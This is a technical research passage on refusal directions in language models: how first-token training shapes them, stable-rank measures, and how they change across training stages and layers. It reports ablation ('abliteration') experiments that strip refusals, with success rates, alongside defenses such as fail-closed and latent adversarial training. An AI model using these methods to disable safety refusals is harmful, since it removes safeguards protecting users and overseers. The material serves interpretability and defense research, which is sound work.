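The argument starts at the last layer. Let $h$ be the activation there just before the model writes the first token of its reply. The output matrix $W$ has one column $w_k$ for each token $k$ in the vocabulary, and the model computes a score $o_k = w_k^\top h + b_k$ for each token, where $b_k$ is a constant. It then converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. If the training example begins with token $r$, the loss on that token is

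$$\ell = -\log p_r = -o_r + \log \sum_k e^{o_k}.$$

Raising the score $o_k$ changes this loss at the rate $p_k$, or $p_k - 1$ if $k$ is the target token. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the activation is

$$\nabla_h \ell = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_r = W(p - e_r),$$

where $e_r$ is a vector with a 1 in position $r$ and zeros elsewhere. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation towards $w_r$ and away from the average of the columns, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal starts with "I", every harmful prompt gets a push towards the same vector.

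To measure how varied these pushes are, stack the target vectors for $N$ prompts into a matrix $E$. Each row has a single 1, so $E^\top E$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries $c_k$ count how often each token opens a refusal. These counts are the squared singular values of $E$, and they add up to $N$. The stable rank, which divides their sum by the largest, is therefore

$$\text{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k} = \frac{1}{\text{frequency of the commonest opening}}.$$

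The stable rank is 1 if all refusals start alike and 8 if there are eight equally common openings. Rare openings barely raise it. If there are 16 openings and one of them starts half of the refusals, the stable rank is only 2.

The gradients also depend on the model's predictions, which can hide much of this variety. Suppose the model is nearly certain to start every reply with "Sure", and the training data has $m$ equally common refusal openings. Every row of $P - E$, where $P$ stacks the predictions, then contains the same push away from "Sure", and the stable rank is $2m/(m+1)$. Eight openings give a stable rank of 1.78 instead of 8, and it stays below 2 however many openings there are. When Labunets paired 80 fixed prompts with 1 to 16 openings, the stable rank of the last layer's gradients did level off quickly, though it was about twice as high at layer 7.

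Training changes activations indirectly, by updating the weights, so a gradient is not itself a change in activations. Labunets measured how these updates move activations in OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For each prompt, Labunets took one tiny training step on the first token of a reply, recorded how the activations moved, and restored the weights. At layer 7, steps towards a refusal moved the average activation along the refusal direction. Steps towards a compliant reply or random English words moved it the opposite way. The pattern was less clear at layer 15.

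Labunets subtracted the harmless average from each harmful prompt's activation and compared the resulting vectors with the changes from the training steps. With 60 prompts per dataset, the two sets also had similar stable ranks, about 1 to 3 at layers 7 and 15. Beyond the average, the two sets agreed only partly. At layer 15, their main directions of variation overlapped more for refusals than for the other replies, but at layer 7 the overlap depended more on the dataset than on the type of reply.

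These results fit the proposal but do not show where the refusal direction came from. Labunets took the training steps in the finished chat model, which already had a refusal direction. A step that makes a refusal more likely would probably push activations along that direction however the model had acquired it. A stronger test would be to take the same steps in the base model, before any chat training, and check whether they predict the later direction. The low stable rank is also not specific to refusal, because anything all harmful prompts share, including a representation of harm, would lower it.

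### Before and after refusal training

OLMo-2 is useful because its developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to imitate example replies. Later stages train it on preferred and rejected replies and on tasks with checkable answers. Labunets used 60 prompts from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, to compute refusal directions at each stage.

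The base model rarely refused, and ablation had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all prompts and had a working refusal direction, though ablating it removed far fewer refusals than in later checkpoints. The geometry changed little after that. At every layer, the directions from supervised fine-tuning onwards were closely aligned with the final model's and had similar stable ranks. In the final model, directions from layers 7 to 10 were the most effective, those from earlier layers did almost nothing, and those from later layers were progressively less effective.

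The base model's result says little about whether it has a refusal direction, since ablation cannot remove refusals that the model does not make. Adding a direction is a better test. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* did this with three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and also tried the base model's direction in the other two:

| Version | Harmful prompts refused: unedited / own direction ablated / base direction ablated | Harmless prompts refused: unedited / own direction added / base direction added |
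|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% / 17% / – | 1% / 59% / – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99% / 79% / 99% | 1% / 100% / 85% |
| Instruct | 98% / 1% / 95% | 0% / 100% / 8% |

The base model has a direction that causes refusal, but ablating it from the trained versions barely affects them, and its cosine similarity with their own refusal directions is very low. As in OLMo-2, ablation works less well after supervised fine-tuning alone than in the final chat model. But the two trained Llama models come from separate training runs by different organisations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the later training stages.

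*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* concludes that refusal directions from base models transfer poorly to chat models. This holds in Gemma-2-9B, where ablating the base direction lowered refusals only from 98% to 87%. But in Qwen1.5-0.5B it lowered them from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by ablating the chat model's own direction. The low cosine in Llama may also be partly due to the researchers using a different chat template for the base model and selecting its direction from a different token position.

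Arditi and colleagues ran base models on harmful and harmless prompts and measured how strongly the activations expressed the chat model's refusal direction. This direction separated the two groups of prompts in the base models much as it did in the chat models. The researchers suggest that refusal training repurposes a representation that already exists in the base model.

These findings are compatible. Suppose the difference between the harmful and harmless averages is (10, 1) in the base model and (2, 10) in the chat model. The cosine between these vectors is only 0.29, yet the base model's harmful average lies 2.9 units further along the chat direction than its harmless average. If prompts within each group vary by much less than that along the chat direction, it cleanly separates the base model's harmful and harmless prompts. Pretraining could therefore supply a representation of harm,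 and refusal training could add a larger component tied to refusal.

### Changing how refusals begin

To test the effect of varied refusal openings, Labunets fine-tuned the final OLMo-2 1B model to refuse harmless chemistry questions. Each run used the same 40 questions, but the number of different first tokens in the refusals was 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16, with each token used about equally often. Models learn at different speeds from different data, so Labunets compared the first checkpoint in each run that refused at least 60% of the questions.

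More varied openings raised the stable rank of the activation differences, mainly in middle and late layers. They also made it less effective to ablate a single direction extracted at layer 8. During training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 0.55 with eight openings and 0.375 with 16.

In a simple model of how varied openings could have this effect, each opening has its own refusal component, and the components are equal in length and perpendicular to one another. The difference-in-means vector is their average, and ablating it removes a fraction $1/m$ of each component's squared length, where $m$ is the number of openings. That is 100% with one opening and about 6% with 16. Real refusal components probably overlap much more, since ablation still worked quite well with 16 openings. Ablating all 16 components together would stop the refusals in this model, but Labunets did not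 test ablating several directions.

The evidence that a higher stable rank causes the resistance is correlational. Changing the openings changed both the stable rank and the effect of ablation, and Labunets did not vary one while holding the other fixed. With both 8 and 16 openings, the effect of ablation peaked briefly during training and then declined, so a comparison after longer training might show a different gap. Labunets also computed each direction from the same prompts used to test it, and started from a model that could already refuse.

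An earlier test without any fine-tuning gives even weaker evidence. Labunets selected groups of harmful prompts so that the openings of their refusals in the dataset varied more in some groups than in others. Groups with more varied openings had higher stable ranks and slightly smaller drops in refusal after ablation. But different groups contained different requests, so the extra dimensions could reflect a wider range of topics. The openings of the model's own refusals also varied much less than those in the dataset.

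All of this comes from one small model and English prompts. The derivation covers only supervised fine-tuning and the first token of the reply, so later tokens and other training methods could add other directions.

Training on longer refusals seems to have a similar effect in other models. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) fine-tuned models on extended refusals, and their refusal rates stayed above 90% after a single direction was ablated. "Abliteration" is an informal name for removing refusal by this kind of ablation. It also made these models less coherent, which suggests that refusal had become more entangled with other abilities. Extended refusals change much more than the first token, so the result supports the general idea that training text shapes the geometry, but not the specific role of the opening.

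### Training against ablation

A more direct way to change the geometry is to train a model with its refusal direction removed. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) does this in ten rounds. Each round uses gradient descent to find a new refusal direction, ablates it and all earlier ones at every layer, and trains the model to still refuse harmful requests and to keep its normal replies to harmless ones.

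In the resulting version of Llama-3 8B, ablating all ten directions raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0% to 1%. A comparison model, trained with only the newest direction ablated in each round, could reuse the older ones. Ablating all ten of that model's directions raised the success rate to 97%. Training can therefore determine whether refusal survives the ablation of particular directions.

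The first model's ten directions appear to differ in importance. Only five of them lowered compliance with harmless requests below 80% when added, and the last five were hardly active on harmful prompts. The final round also trained the model to refuse under the same ablation used in the test, so the model must have learned some mechanism outside the ten directions. Coalson and Hong think the later rounds may have produced non-linear mechanisms that a search for directions cannot capture.

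Training for robustness can concentrate refusal in fewer directions. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activations to provoke harmful replies and trains the model to resist. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) studied its effect on Llama-2-7B-chat, using differences in activations between paired harmful and harmless prompts. After this training, the first two components of these differences accounted for about 74% of the variance, with over 54% in the first alone. In the original model and one given another form of adversarial training, the first component accounted for 44 to 49% and the second for about 5%.

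Most of that change came from the second component, which grew from about 5% to 20%. If these are shares of total squared length, the stable rank was about 1.8 after latent adversarial training and 2.0 to 2.3 in the other two models. So the refusal signal became more concentrated in two dimensions, but not much closer to one-dimensional.

### Three training methods, layer by layer

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares three training methods across the whole network. The researchers trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with each method: supervised fine-tuning, the same fine-tuning with written reasoning added about whether a request was safe, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They then computed a refusal direction at every layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

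In all three models, each kind of training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those produced by the other methods. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO gave more similar directions than either did to reasoning-based training. The agreement varied with depth:

- In Gemma, all three directions moved partly back together in layers 13 to 21 of 42. Those from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO then drifted apart slowly, with their cosine falling from 0.80 to 0.72.
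- In Qwen, only supervised fine-tuning and ORPO moved back together in the middle layers.
- In Llama, the three directions moved back together least.

These differences are consistent with the stable geometry in OLMo-2 because each OLMo-2 checkpoint continued from the previous one, whereas these models are separate runs from the same base. Later training may preserve a direction that an earlier stage established, even though different initial training would have produced another one.

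The length of the difference vector, relative to the size of the activations, also depended on the training method. With supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, it peaked in layers 22 to 27 of Llama's 32 and in layers 22 to 30 of Qwen's 36. With reasoning-based training, it rose gradually in both models. In Gemma, however, it kept growing in late layers with ORPO.

The first token of the reply may explain the gradual rise. After reasoning-based training, Gemma and Qwen began their replies to both harmful and harmless prompts with the same marker, which opens a block of reasoning. The first token then carries no information about refusal, so the loss on it does not train the model to separate the two groups at the end of the prompt. But Llama's difference vector also grew gradually, even though Llama did not always write this marker. The comparison is also confounded because ORPO used different training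 prompts from the other two methods.

Fine-tuning a finished chat model for other purposes can change the refusal direction again. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared directions at a fixed middle layer before and after such fine-tuning. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 across versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 0.71 to 0.98 across versions of Qwen-1.7B. This similarity was only weakly related to how much safety the model had lost, and some models became less safe even though their direction barely changed.

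Fine-tuning can also shift the best layer and token position for extracting the refusal direction, according to *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). The original model's direction may still be useful at the new layer. In a Llama-2-7B chat model fine-tuned on medical data, writing that direction into the weights at the new layer reduced the success rate of one jailbreak method from 31% to 4%.

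### Where the causal effects lie

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* patched activations from harmless prompts into runs on harmful ones, one layer at a time, to find the layers that affect refusal most. It measured how far each patch shifted the model's preference from a refusal token to a compliance token. The shift was largest in late layers with every training method. In Llama, after supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, the shift was smallest at layer 12 and then grew through the late layers.

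Different training methods can produce a late peak through different components. In Llama, an attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect after supervised fine-tuning, and it worked against refusal. After reasoning-based training, the MLP in layer 31 had the largest effect, and it promoted refusal.

Eight of the nine trained models also showed a positive effect at the first layer. The researchers infer that the base models had already learned concepts of harm. But if a patch at the first layer covers the words of the request, it effectively replaces the harmful request with a harmless one, so the effect could appear even if the base models had not learned these concepts.

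However, steering was less effective in late layers. The researchers added refusal directions either at the five layers where the difference vector was relatively longest or at the five with the largest patching effects. In Gemma with reasoning-based training, the relatively longest vectors were in layers 24 to 26 and 36 to 37, but the researchers used layers 22 to 26 instead to avoid the late layers, where patching had broad effects. Adding the direction at layers 22 to 26 cut the jailbreak success rate from 36.0% to 17.2%. Adding it at the five layers with the largest patching effects, which lay between layers 27 and 40, cut the rate only from 38.0% to 32.8%. Qwen showed a similar gap after supervised fine-tuning, but steering at the more effective layers also lowered its MMLU score from 59% to 30%.

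The researchers interpret the layers with relatively long difference vectors as recognising harm and those with large patching effects as carrying out the refusal. The strength of the edits could explain part of the gap between these two sets of layers. If every steering vector had the same length, each edit would have been smaller relative to the activations in late layers, which are larger. Scaling the edit to the activations at each layer would show how much of the gap comes from depth itself.

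## Does low dimensionality at one layer hold across the network?

Suppose researchers find that refusal occupies only two dimensions at layer 12 of a model. They might then draw any of three conclusions about the whole network:

- Every layer has a small refusal subspace, though not necessarily the same one.
- All the layers' refusal subspaces together span few dimensions.
- One small subspace controls refusal everywhere, so removing it throughout the network stops refusal.

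If the refusal directions from all layers together span only a few dimensions, the subspace at each layer must also be small, because it cannot have more dimensions than the combined span. But small subspaces at each layer can add up to a large span. A 32-layer model with one refusal direction per layer would use 32 dimensions in total if each direction were perpendicular to all the others. With a three-dimensional subspace at each layer, the total could be anything from 3 to 96.

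The claim about control is about how editing the activations affects refusal. Finding that the refusal directions from all layers together span few dimensions does not establish this claim, because a direction that separates refused from answered requests may have no effect on refusal. Control also does not require a small combined span. If later layers compute their refusal signals from an early one, removing the early signal can stop refusal even if the later signals occupy many dimensions.

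### Stacking the directions from every layer

To measure the combined span, take one unit refusal direction from each of $L$ layers and stack them as the rows of a matrix. Suppose every pair has the same cosine similarity, $c$. The squared singular values of the matrix are then the eigenvalues of the $L \times L$ table of cosines. One eigenvalue is $1 + (L-1)c$, for the component that all the directions share, and the other $L-1$ are each $1-c$. They add up to $L$, so

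$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{L}{1 + (L-1)c}.$$

For 32 layers, this gives:

| Cosine between any two layers | Stable rank | Components for 80% of the squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 26 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 |

In all four cases the directions span exactly 32 dimensions. At a cosine of 0.3, the stable rank is 3.1, but three directions would not describe the whole set. One shared direction accounts for 32% of the squared length, and the other 68% is spread evenly over the remaining 31 dimensions. The exact dimension count can also be misleading, because sampling noise makes every estimated direction slightly different. If the true direction were the same at all 32 layers and noise lowered every cosine to 0.97, the estimates would still span 32 dimensions, with a stable rank of 1.03.

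In real models, the cosine between two layers' directions varies from pair to pair. Suppose the direction turns steadily, with a cosine of 0.894 between neighbouring layers, as in the earlier worked example. The first and last layers' directions then have a cosine of only 0.03, but the stacked stable rank is still about 2.4. If the cosine halves with every two layers of separation, roughly as it did for the risk-taking directions, the stable rank is about 5.8.

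A low stable rank can also obscure the layers that matter most. Suppose 15 early layers have mutually perpendicular directions and the other 17 share a single direction. The stable rank is 32/17, or 1.9, although the directions span 16 dimensions. The late direction dominates because it appears at more layers, regardless of its effect on refusal. In the three-model replication, Llama-3.1-8B had a bright square in its late layers, but its most effective vectors came from layers before the square.

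### How many dimensions each layer has

*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) compares three base models with their chat versions. At each layer, Nakamura subtracted the base model's last-token activation from the chat model's for 200 harmful prompts, then counted how many components were needed to account for 95% of the total squared length of the differences. Both models need the same chat template for this comparison. Giving the base model plain text instead inflated the count by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9, because the differences then included the effect of the formatting.

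| Model | Count at three layers | Average over layers | Average after subtracting the shift on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 (layer 14), 17 (layer 16), 13 (layer 18) | 12 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27 (layer 19), 24 (layer 21), 23 (layer 23) | 17 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 (layer 13), 19 (layer 18), 49 (layer 24) | 16 | 59 |

These counts are all small compared with the 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream, but they vary across layers. In Qwen, the count rises almost tenfold from layer 13 to layer 24, so a measurement at layer 13 would badly underestimate the count at layer 24. In Llama and Gemma, the count falls over the layers shown.

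The averages of 12 to 17 include everything that chat training changed on harmful prompts, and much of that change also occurs on harmless ones. The largest component had an average cosine of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the ordinary refusal direction. When Nakamura subtracted the average change on harmless prompts, this cosine rose to between 0.50 and 0.86, and the counts also rose (last column). The counts rose because the subtraction removes a large shared component, so the smaller existing components make up more of what remains.

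The number of dimensions also depends on the threshold. At 80% of the squared length instead of 95%, the count before this subtraction averages 1 in Llama and Gemma and about 1.2 in Qwen over a band of middle layers. Someone could therefore describe the same activations as having one dimension or several dozen.

Concepts other than refusal also have low component counts. The same measurement gave 1.9 to 2.7 times as many components for the difference between English and French, or between questions and statements, as for the safety prompts. Any concept that a model represents roughly linearly should occupy few dimensions. Nakamura adds that a widely distributed, non-linear computation can still write its result into a few dimensions, so the count describes only the result of the computation.

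The number of components also depends on which refusals a researcher includes, since over-refusal takes more components than harmful refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. Maskey and colleagues also measured how well the prompts in that model formed separate groups, using a silhouette score that runs from −1 to 1. Grouping by task peaked at 0.45 at layer 12. Within a task, grouping by whether the model answered or over-refused peaked at only 0.17, at a later layer. A count at layer 12 may therefore reflect how the model sorts tasks more than how it refuses.

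Both sets of measurements support the view that refusal directions occupy a small subspace at individual layers, at least for harmful requests. Neither includes a comparison of subspaces from different layers, so those subspaces could still span a large space when combined.

### Can one layer stand in for the rest?

A small refusal subspace at layer 12 implies a small one at later layers only if refusal information passes from layer 12 onwards entirely through the subspace researchers found, and later layers do not increase its dimension.

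Even then, the argument would not apply to layers before 12. It also would not show that the subspaces from different layers together span few dimensions, because each later layer could rotate the subspace into new dimensions without enlarging it.

The premise about information is doubtful because attention reads from every earlier token position. Researchers usually extract a refusal direction at one position near the end of the prompt. If a word in the middle of the request carries a separate sign of danger, and an attention head at layer 14 copies that sign to the last position, a measurement of the last position at layer 12 would miss it, however many directions the measurement included. Xu and colleagues found something like this in Qwen3.5-VL-27B, where patching one layer at the last position removed fewer refusals than patching the same layer at 22 positions.

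Ablating the direction at every token position only partly solves this problem, because other positions may use different directions, such as the separate harmfulness direction at the end of the request.

Researchers may also have missed directions at the position they did study. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out undiscovered regions that mediate refusal. Even a reliable estimate of one direction does not rule out others. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the direction that separates refused harmful prompts from answered benign ones was very stable across small random samples at layer 20. But the direction for refusals of benign prompts had an average cosine of only 0.10 with the reference version of that harmful-prompt direction. With a different reference set, the average was 0.39. Noise may explain part of the low similarity, because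 the direction for benign refusals was less stable. Still, an experimenter who studied only refusals of harmful prompts could get nearly the same vector every time and miss most of the other direction.

In Winninger's results for Qwen3-4B, removing five directions taken from a refusal cone gave a 56% success rate on harmful requests. Another baseline grouped the harmful prompts by topic and computed a difference-in-means vector for each group. Removing five of those vectors gave 91%, close to the 92% from five directions found with a Recursive Feature Machine. All three sets have five dimensions, so the cone search must have missed something that the model uses to refuse.

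Some evidence also supports the premise. Arditi and colleagues stopped most refusals in all 13 of their models by subtracting a vector at a single layer, across all token positions. If much refusal information had bypassed that vector, the edit should have failed more often. However, subtraction also pushes activations away from refusal, which could cancel a signal that arrives by another route. The result is therefore weaker evidence than a clean removal would be.

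### How later layers can add dimensions

Transformer layers are not linear, so activations that lie in a low-dimensional subspace at one layer may span more dimensions at the next. A linear map cannot increase the dimension of a subspace. For example, it can turn a line into another line or a point, but not into a plane.

Suppose that at one layer, refusal depends on a single number, $t$, so that all the relevant activations lie on a line. The next layer computes both $t$ and its square:

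$$t \;\mapsto\; (t, t^2).$$

Prompts at $t$ = −1, 0 and 1 move to (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). These points lie on a curve that spans two dimensions. The vectors (−1, 1) and (1, 1) are perpendicular, so the stable rank of the set rises from 1 to 2.

An MLP can do this without computing exact squares, because many of its neurons stay close to zero until their input passes some threshold. If two neurons respond to the same signal at different thresholds and write in different directions, the activation first moves along one direction and then bends towards the other as the signal grows. Ten such neurons, each with its own threshold and direction, could bend a line through ten dimensions.

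The stable rank may not reflect the bend. For prompts at $t$ = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the new points are (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and (4, 16). Their stable rank is only 1.004 because nearly all of their length lies along one direction, even though they span two.

In this example, the points span more dimensions after the layer, but the single variable $t$ still controls them. Setting $t$ to zero before the layer runs sends every point to (0, 0), which removes both dimensions. A model could therefore have one small subspace that controls refusal even if the refusal activations across all its layers span many dimensions.

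Non-linear layers can also reduce the number of dimensions. If several detectors each add to a total and a later neuron responds only to that total, one direction after the neuron may replace several before it. Because layers can increase or reduce the number of dimensions, the number at one layer doesn't set an upper or lower limit for the next.

### A bound on the stable rank

Labunets gives a theorem for the simpler case in which a layer acts as one invertible linear map on every prompt. Let $A$ be a matrix with one row per prompt, and let $B$ be the map. The condition number $\kappa(B)$ is the most that $B$ stretches any direction divided by the least. Then

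$$\frac{\text{sr}(A)}{\kappa(B)^2} \;\le\; \text{sr}(AB) \;\le\; \kappa(B)^2\,\text{sr}(A),$$

where sr is the stable rank.

The proof follows from the definition of stable rank, which is the total squared length of the rows divided by their squared length along the main direction. The map multiplies the numerator by at most the square of its largest stretch factor and the denominator by at least the square of its smallest, so the ratio can grow by at most $\kappa(B)^2$. Applying the same argument to the inverse map, which has the same condition number, gives the lower limit.

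For example, suppose a matrix has singular values of 3 and 2, so its stable rank is 13/9, or 1.44. A map that stretches the second direction by 1.5 and leaves the first alone makes both values 3 and raises the stable rank to 2. The map has a condition number of 1.5, so the theorem allows the stable rank to grow by a factor of up to 2.25, while the actual factor is 1.38.

Over several layers, the limits on how much the stable rank can change multiply. If every layer has a condition number of 1.5, the stable rank can change by a factor of at most 2.25 after one layer, 25.6 after four and about 657 after eight. A matrix with 60 rows cannot have a stable rank above 60, so if the stable rank starts at 1, the upper limit rules out nothing after six layers. The limit grows quickly because it allows for the worst case, in which each layer stretches the directions that were weakest before it and shrinks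 the strongest. In practice, one layer may undo some of the stretching of another.

Assuming one shared map is also unrealistic. For small changes, a layer acts like its Jacobian, the matrix describing how each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. In a transformer, this matrix depends on the prompt, partly because attention patterns depend on it. Labunets therefore presents the theorem as an idealised condition and warns that the product of the condition numbers can become "numerically vacuous".

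Even a tighter bound would not show that the refusal directions from all layers together span only a few dimensions. A rotation has a condition number of 1, so it leaves the stable rank unchanged, but it can turn a refusal direction by 90 degrees. If every layer rotated the direction into a new dimension, the stable rank would be 1 at each of 32 layers and 32 for the stacked directions.

### Measured changes between layers 15 and 7

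Labunets measured how much the stable rank changes between layers 15 and 7 of OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer model. The transfer factor is the stable rank at layer 7 divided by the stable rank at layer 15, so a factor above 1 means that the vectors are more spread out at layer 7. The comparison runs from the later layer to the earlier one because the measurements start with gradients, which training computes backwards from the output.

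The tests used two kinds of matrix. Raw gradients show how the loss on the first token of a reply would respond to a change in each activation. Activation updates show how the activations actually moved after one tiny training step. Each row of the table covers nine sets of 80 prompts and refusals, with 1 to 16 different openings:

| Vectors | How the openings varied | Mean factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
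| Raw gradients | Same prompts, different refusals | 2.27 | 1.93–2.47 |
| Raw gradients | Different prompts | 2.16 | 1.67–2.99 |
| Activation updates | Different prompts | 0.83 | 0.70–1.09 |

These changes are tiny compared with the factor of 657 that a condition number of 1.5 per layer would allow. With a shared map, a condition number of only about 1.05 per layer would allow a factor of 2.2 over eight layers. It is less certain whether the spread increases or decreases. After Labunets fine-tuned the model on refusals with varied openings, the activation updates became slightly more spread out between the last layer and the middle ones instead of less.

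In the test with 16 openings and fixed prompts, Labunets also fitted a single linear map from the layer-15 gradients to the layer-7 gradients. The map used the 20 main directions at layer 15, which contained 99.8% of the gradients' squared length. Its predictions had an average cosine of 0.81 with the real layer-7 gradients, but the squared error was 35% of their squared length. So a single linear map captures only part of the relation between the two layers' gradients, even on the prompts used to fit it.

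Fitting the map with 20 directions instead of 10 reproduced the gradients better but made the theorem less useful, because the map stretched some directions far more than others. Its condition number rose from 2.55 to 15.43, which raised the factor the theorem allows from 6.5 to 238.

A gradient describes what would change the loss, while a refusal direction describes how activations differ between refused and answered requests, so none of these gradient matrices is a refusal subspace. If the next word depends strongly on a coordinate that has the same value for every prompt, the gradient will point partly along that coordinate, but the difference between the harmful and harmless averages will not. The gradient can also vanish when refusal is strongest, because the loss can't fall any further once the model gives the target word a probability of 1.

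Training changes activations only through the weights, so the activation updates can contract between layers 15 and 7 while the gradients expand. The updates come closer to the refusal geometry but do not match it. At layer 7, their main axis had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction across seven datasets.

For refusal itself, the differences between harmful prompts' activations and the harmless average had a low stable rank at layers 7 and 15 of OLMo-2. At most other layers, their stable rank was also close to that of the updates. This suggests that the differences lie mostly in small subspaces at many layers of one small model, but it does not show that the layers share a subspace. A layer with a low stable rank may also have little influence on refusal because, as Labunets notes, stable rank measures how concentrated the vectors are, not how strongly they affect behaviour.

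### When ablating one direction affects another

If two directions at one layer are perpendicular, ablating one leaves the projection onto the other unchanged at that layer, but it can still change that projection at later layers. For example, if the activation is (4, 3) and the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second, the second coordinate becomes 5. Ablating the first coordinate beforehand keeps the second at 3.

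Wollschläger and colleagues therefore define a stricter property. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ have representational independence if, at every layer $l$ in the set they measure,

$$\cos\left(x^{(l)}, \lambda\right) = \cos\left(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\left(x^{(l)}, \mu\right) = \cos\left(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\right),$$

where $x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation when the model runs with $\mu$ ablated. In other words, ablating either direction leaves the other's expression unchanged throughout those layers.

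Ablating a direction can raise an activation's cosine with another direction, even when its projection onto that direction stays the same, because the whole vector becomes shorter. For example, ablating the first coordinate of (4, 3) leaves (0, 3), whose cosine with the second axis is 1 instead of 0.6, although the projection is still 3. The effect is small when the ablated direction makes up a small part of the activation. If its cosine with the activation is 0.2, removing it shortens the vector by only 2%.

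Perpendicular refusal directions at one layer can still affect each other in later layers. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector. Ablating either direction reduced the other's cosine similarity with the activations in later layers. Shortening the activations can't explain this drop, because it would have raised the cosine similarity. They saw similar interactions in two more models, using a larger set of harmful requests. Two perpendicular refusal directions at one layer may therefore belong to one connected process, so counting them separately can overstate the number of mechanisms.

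To search for independent directions, the team penalised changes in the two cosines over the first 90% of the layers. They left out the last tenth because constraints so close to the output restricted the model's replies too much. The directions might therefore still interact in those layers. Results varied a lot between runs. For each new direction, the team trained five candidates, kept the one that best suppressed refusal on validation prompts, and repeated the process five times.

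The search found several independent directions, but those it found later had less effect on refusal. This decline might mean that the model has few independent refusal directions, or only that each additional constraint makes the search harder.

Ablating four or more of these directions together in Gemma 2 2B worked better than ablating the single difference-in-means vector. Directional ablation removes the same vectors at every layer, so this experiment directly tests whether one fixed subspace controls refusal. The result suggests that one dimension does not capture all of refusal in this model. But four dimensions out of 2,304 are still very few, so the result is compatible with a small subspace that controls refusal at every layer. The experiment did not measure the combined span of the layers' own refusal directions.

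Independent directions may also contribute to the same decision. Suppose a harmful prompt has a value of 2 along each of two independent directions, a later layer adds the two values, and the model refuses if the total is at least 3. Ablating either direction lowers the total to 2 and stops the refusal without affecting the other direction. Both directions satisfy the definition and both control refusal, but after the addition a single direction controls it. With a stronger prompt that has a value of 3 along each direction, the model would still refuse after losing one direction but not after losing both. Removing several directions should therefore work better than removing one, whether the directions contribute to a shared decision or to separate ones.

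### Does one subspace control refusal everywhere?

The strongest evidence for a single controlling subspace is the 2024 experiment, in which ablating one vector at every layer stopped most refusals in 13 models. Nakamura ran a related test with the main components of the difference between each chat model and its base model. The experiment removed these components from the chat model between 45% and 70% of the way through the network, on 100 new harmful prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, removing one component was enough to bring refusals to nearly zero. The other two models needed more:

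| Components removed | Refusal rate, Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal rate, Llama-3.1-8B | Llama, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.97 | – |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

In Llama, removing 20 components over a wider band, from 30% to 85% of the model's depth, eliminated the remaining refusals. So the number of dimensions an experimenter has to remove depends on how many layers the edit covers, and a number found for one band may not apply to another.

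These numbers are upper limits on how many dimensions are needed to control refusal. In another experiment, ablating one difference-in-means direction at every layer stopped nearly all refusals in the same Llama model. Doing this with Nakamura's components took far more dimensions, probably because they are ranked by how much chat training changed them and not by their effect on refusal. Removing only the second-largest component in Llama had almost no effect. Removing five components instead of three raised the refusal rate from 0.80 to 0.92, though with 100 prompts some of that rise could be chance.

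The result for Gemma needs some caution. Nakamura scored refusals by searching replies for 15 keywords, a method that counts gibberish as a non-refusal. Only the Llama scores were also checked with a language model. Gemma's main component had an average cosine of 0.39 with the refusal direction, and it consists largely of a change that also occurs with harmless prompts. Removing it may have disrupted the model's replies in general, although removing three random directions left the refusal rate at 0.99.

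These tests are also ambiguous, because the formula for the edit fits either removing one fixed set of components from the whole band or removing each layer's own set. The results support a single controlling subspace only if every layer lost the same components. Otherwise, they show just that small subspaces at many layers affect refusal together.

The evidence for a very small controlling subspace is weaker in newer models. In Qwen3-14B, removing five directions left most refusals in place, both with Winninger's method and with the topic-based one, which got harmful answers to only 12% of requests. Both methods might have missed the right directions, so some other five-dimensional subspace could still work. Winninger also found that removing only the second to fifth directions suppressed far fewer refusals than removing all five. These results fit one dominant direction with several weaker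 ones better than five interchangeable directions.

Removing a subspace that combines directions from all the tested layers can still leave most refusals in place. In the three-model replication, the experimenter simultaneously removed the difference-in-means directions of all 15 layers tested in Llama-3.2-1B. Mean compliance reached 0.33, slightly less than the 0.37 from removing the directions of three layers, and the average coherence score fell to 0.82. In that model, whatever sustains most of the refusals either lies outside the span of the 15 directions or depends on them in a way that removing them does not disrupt.
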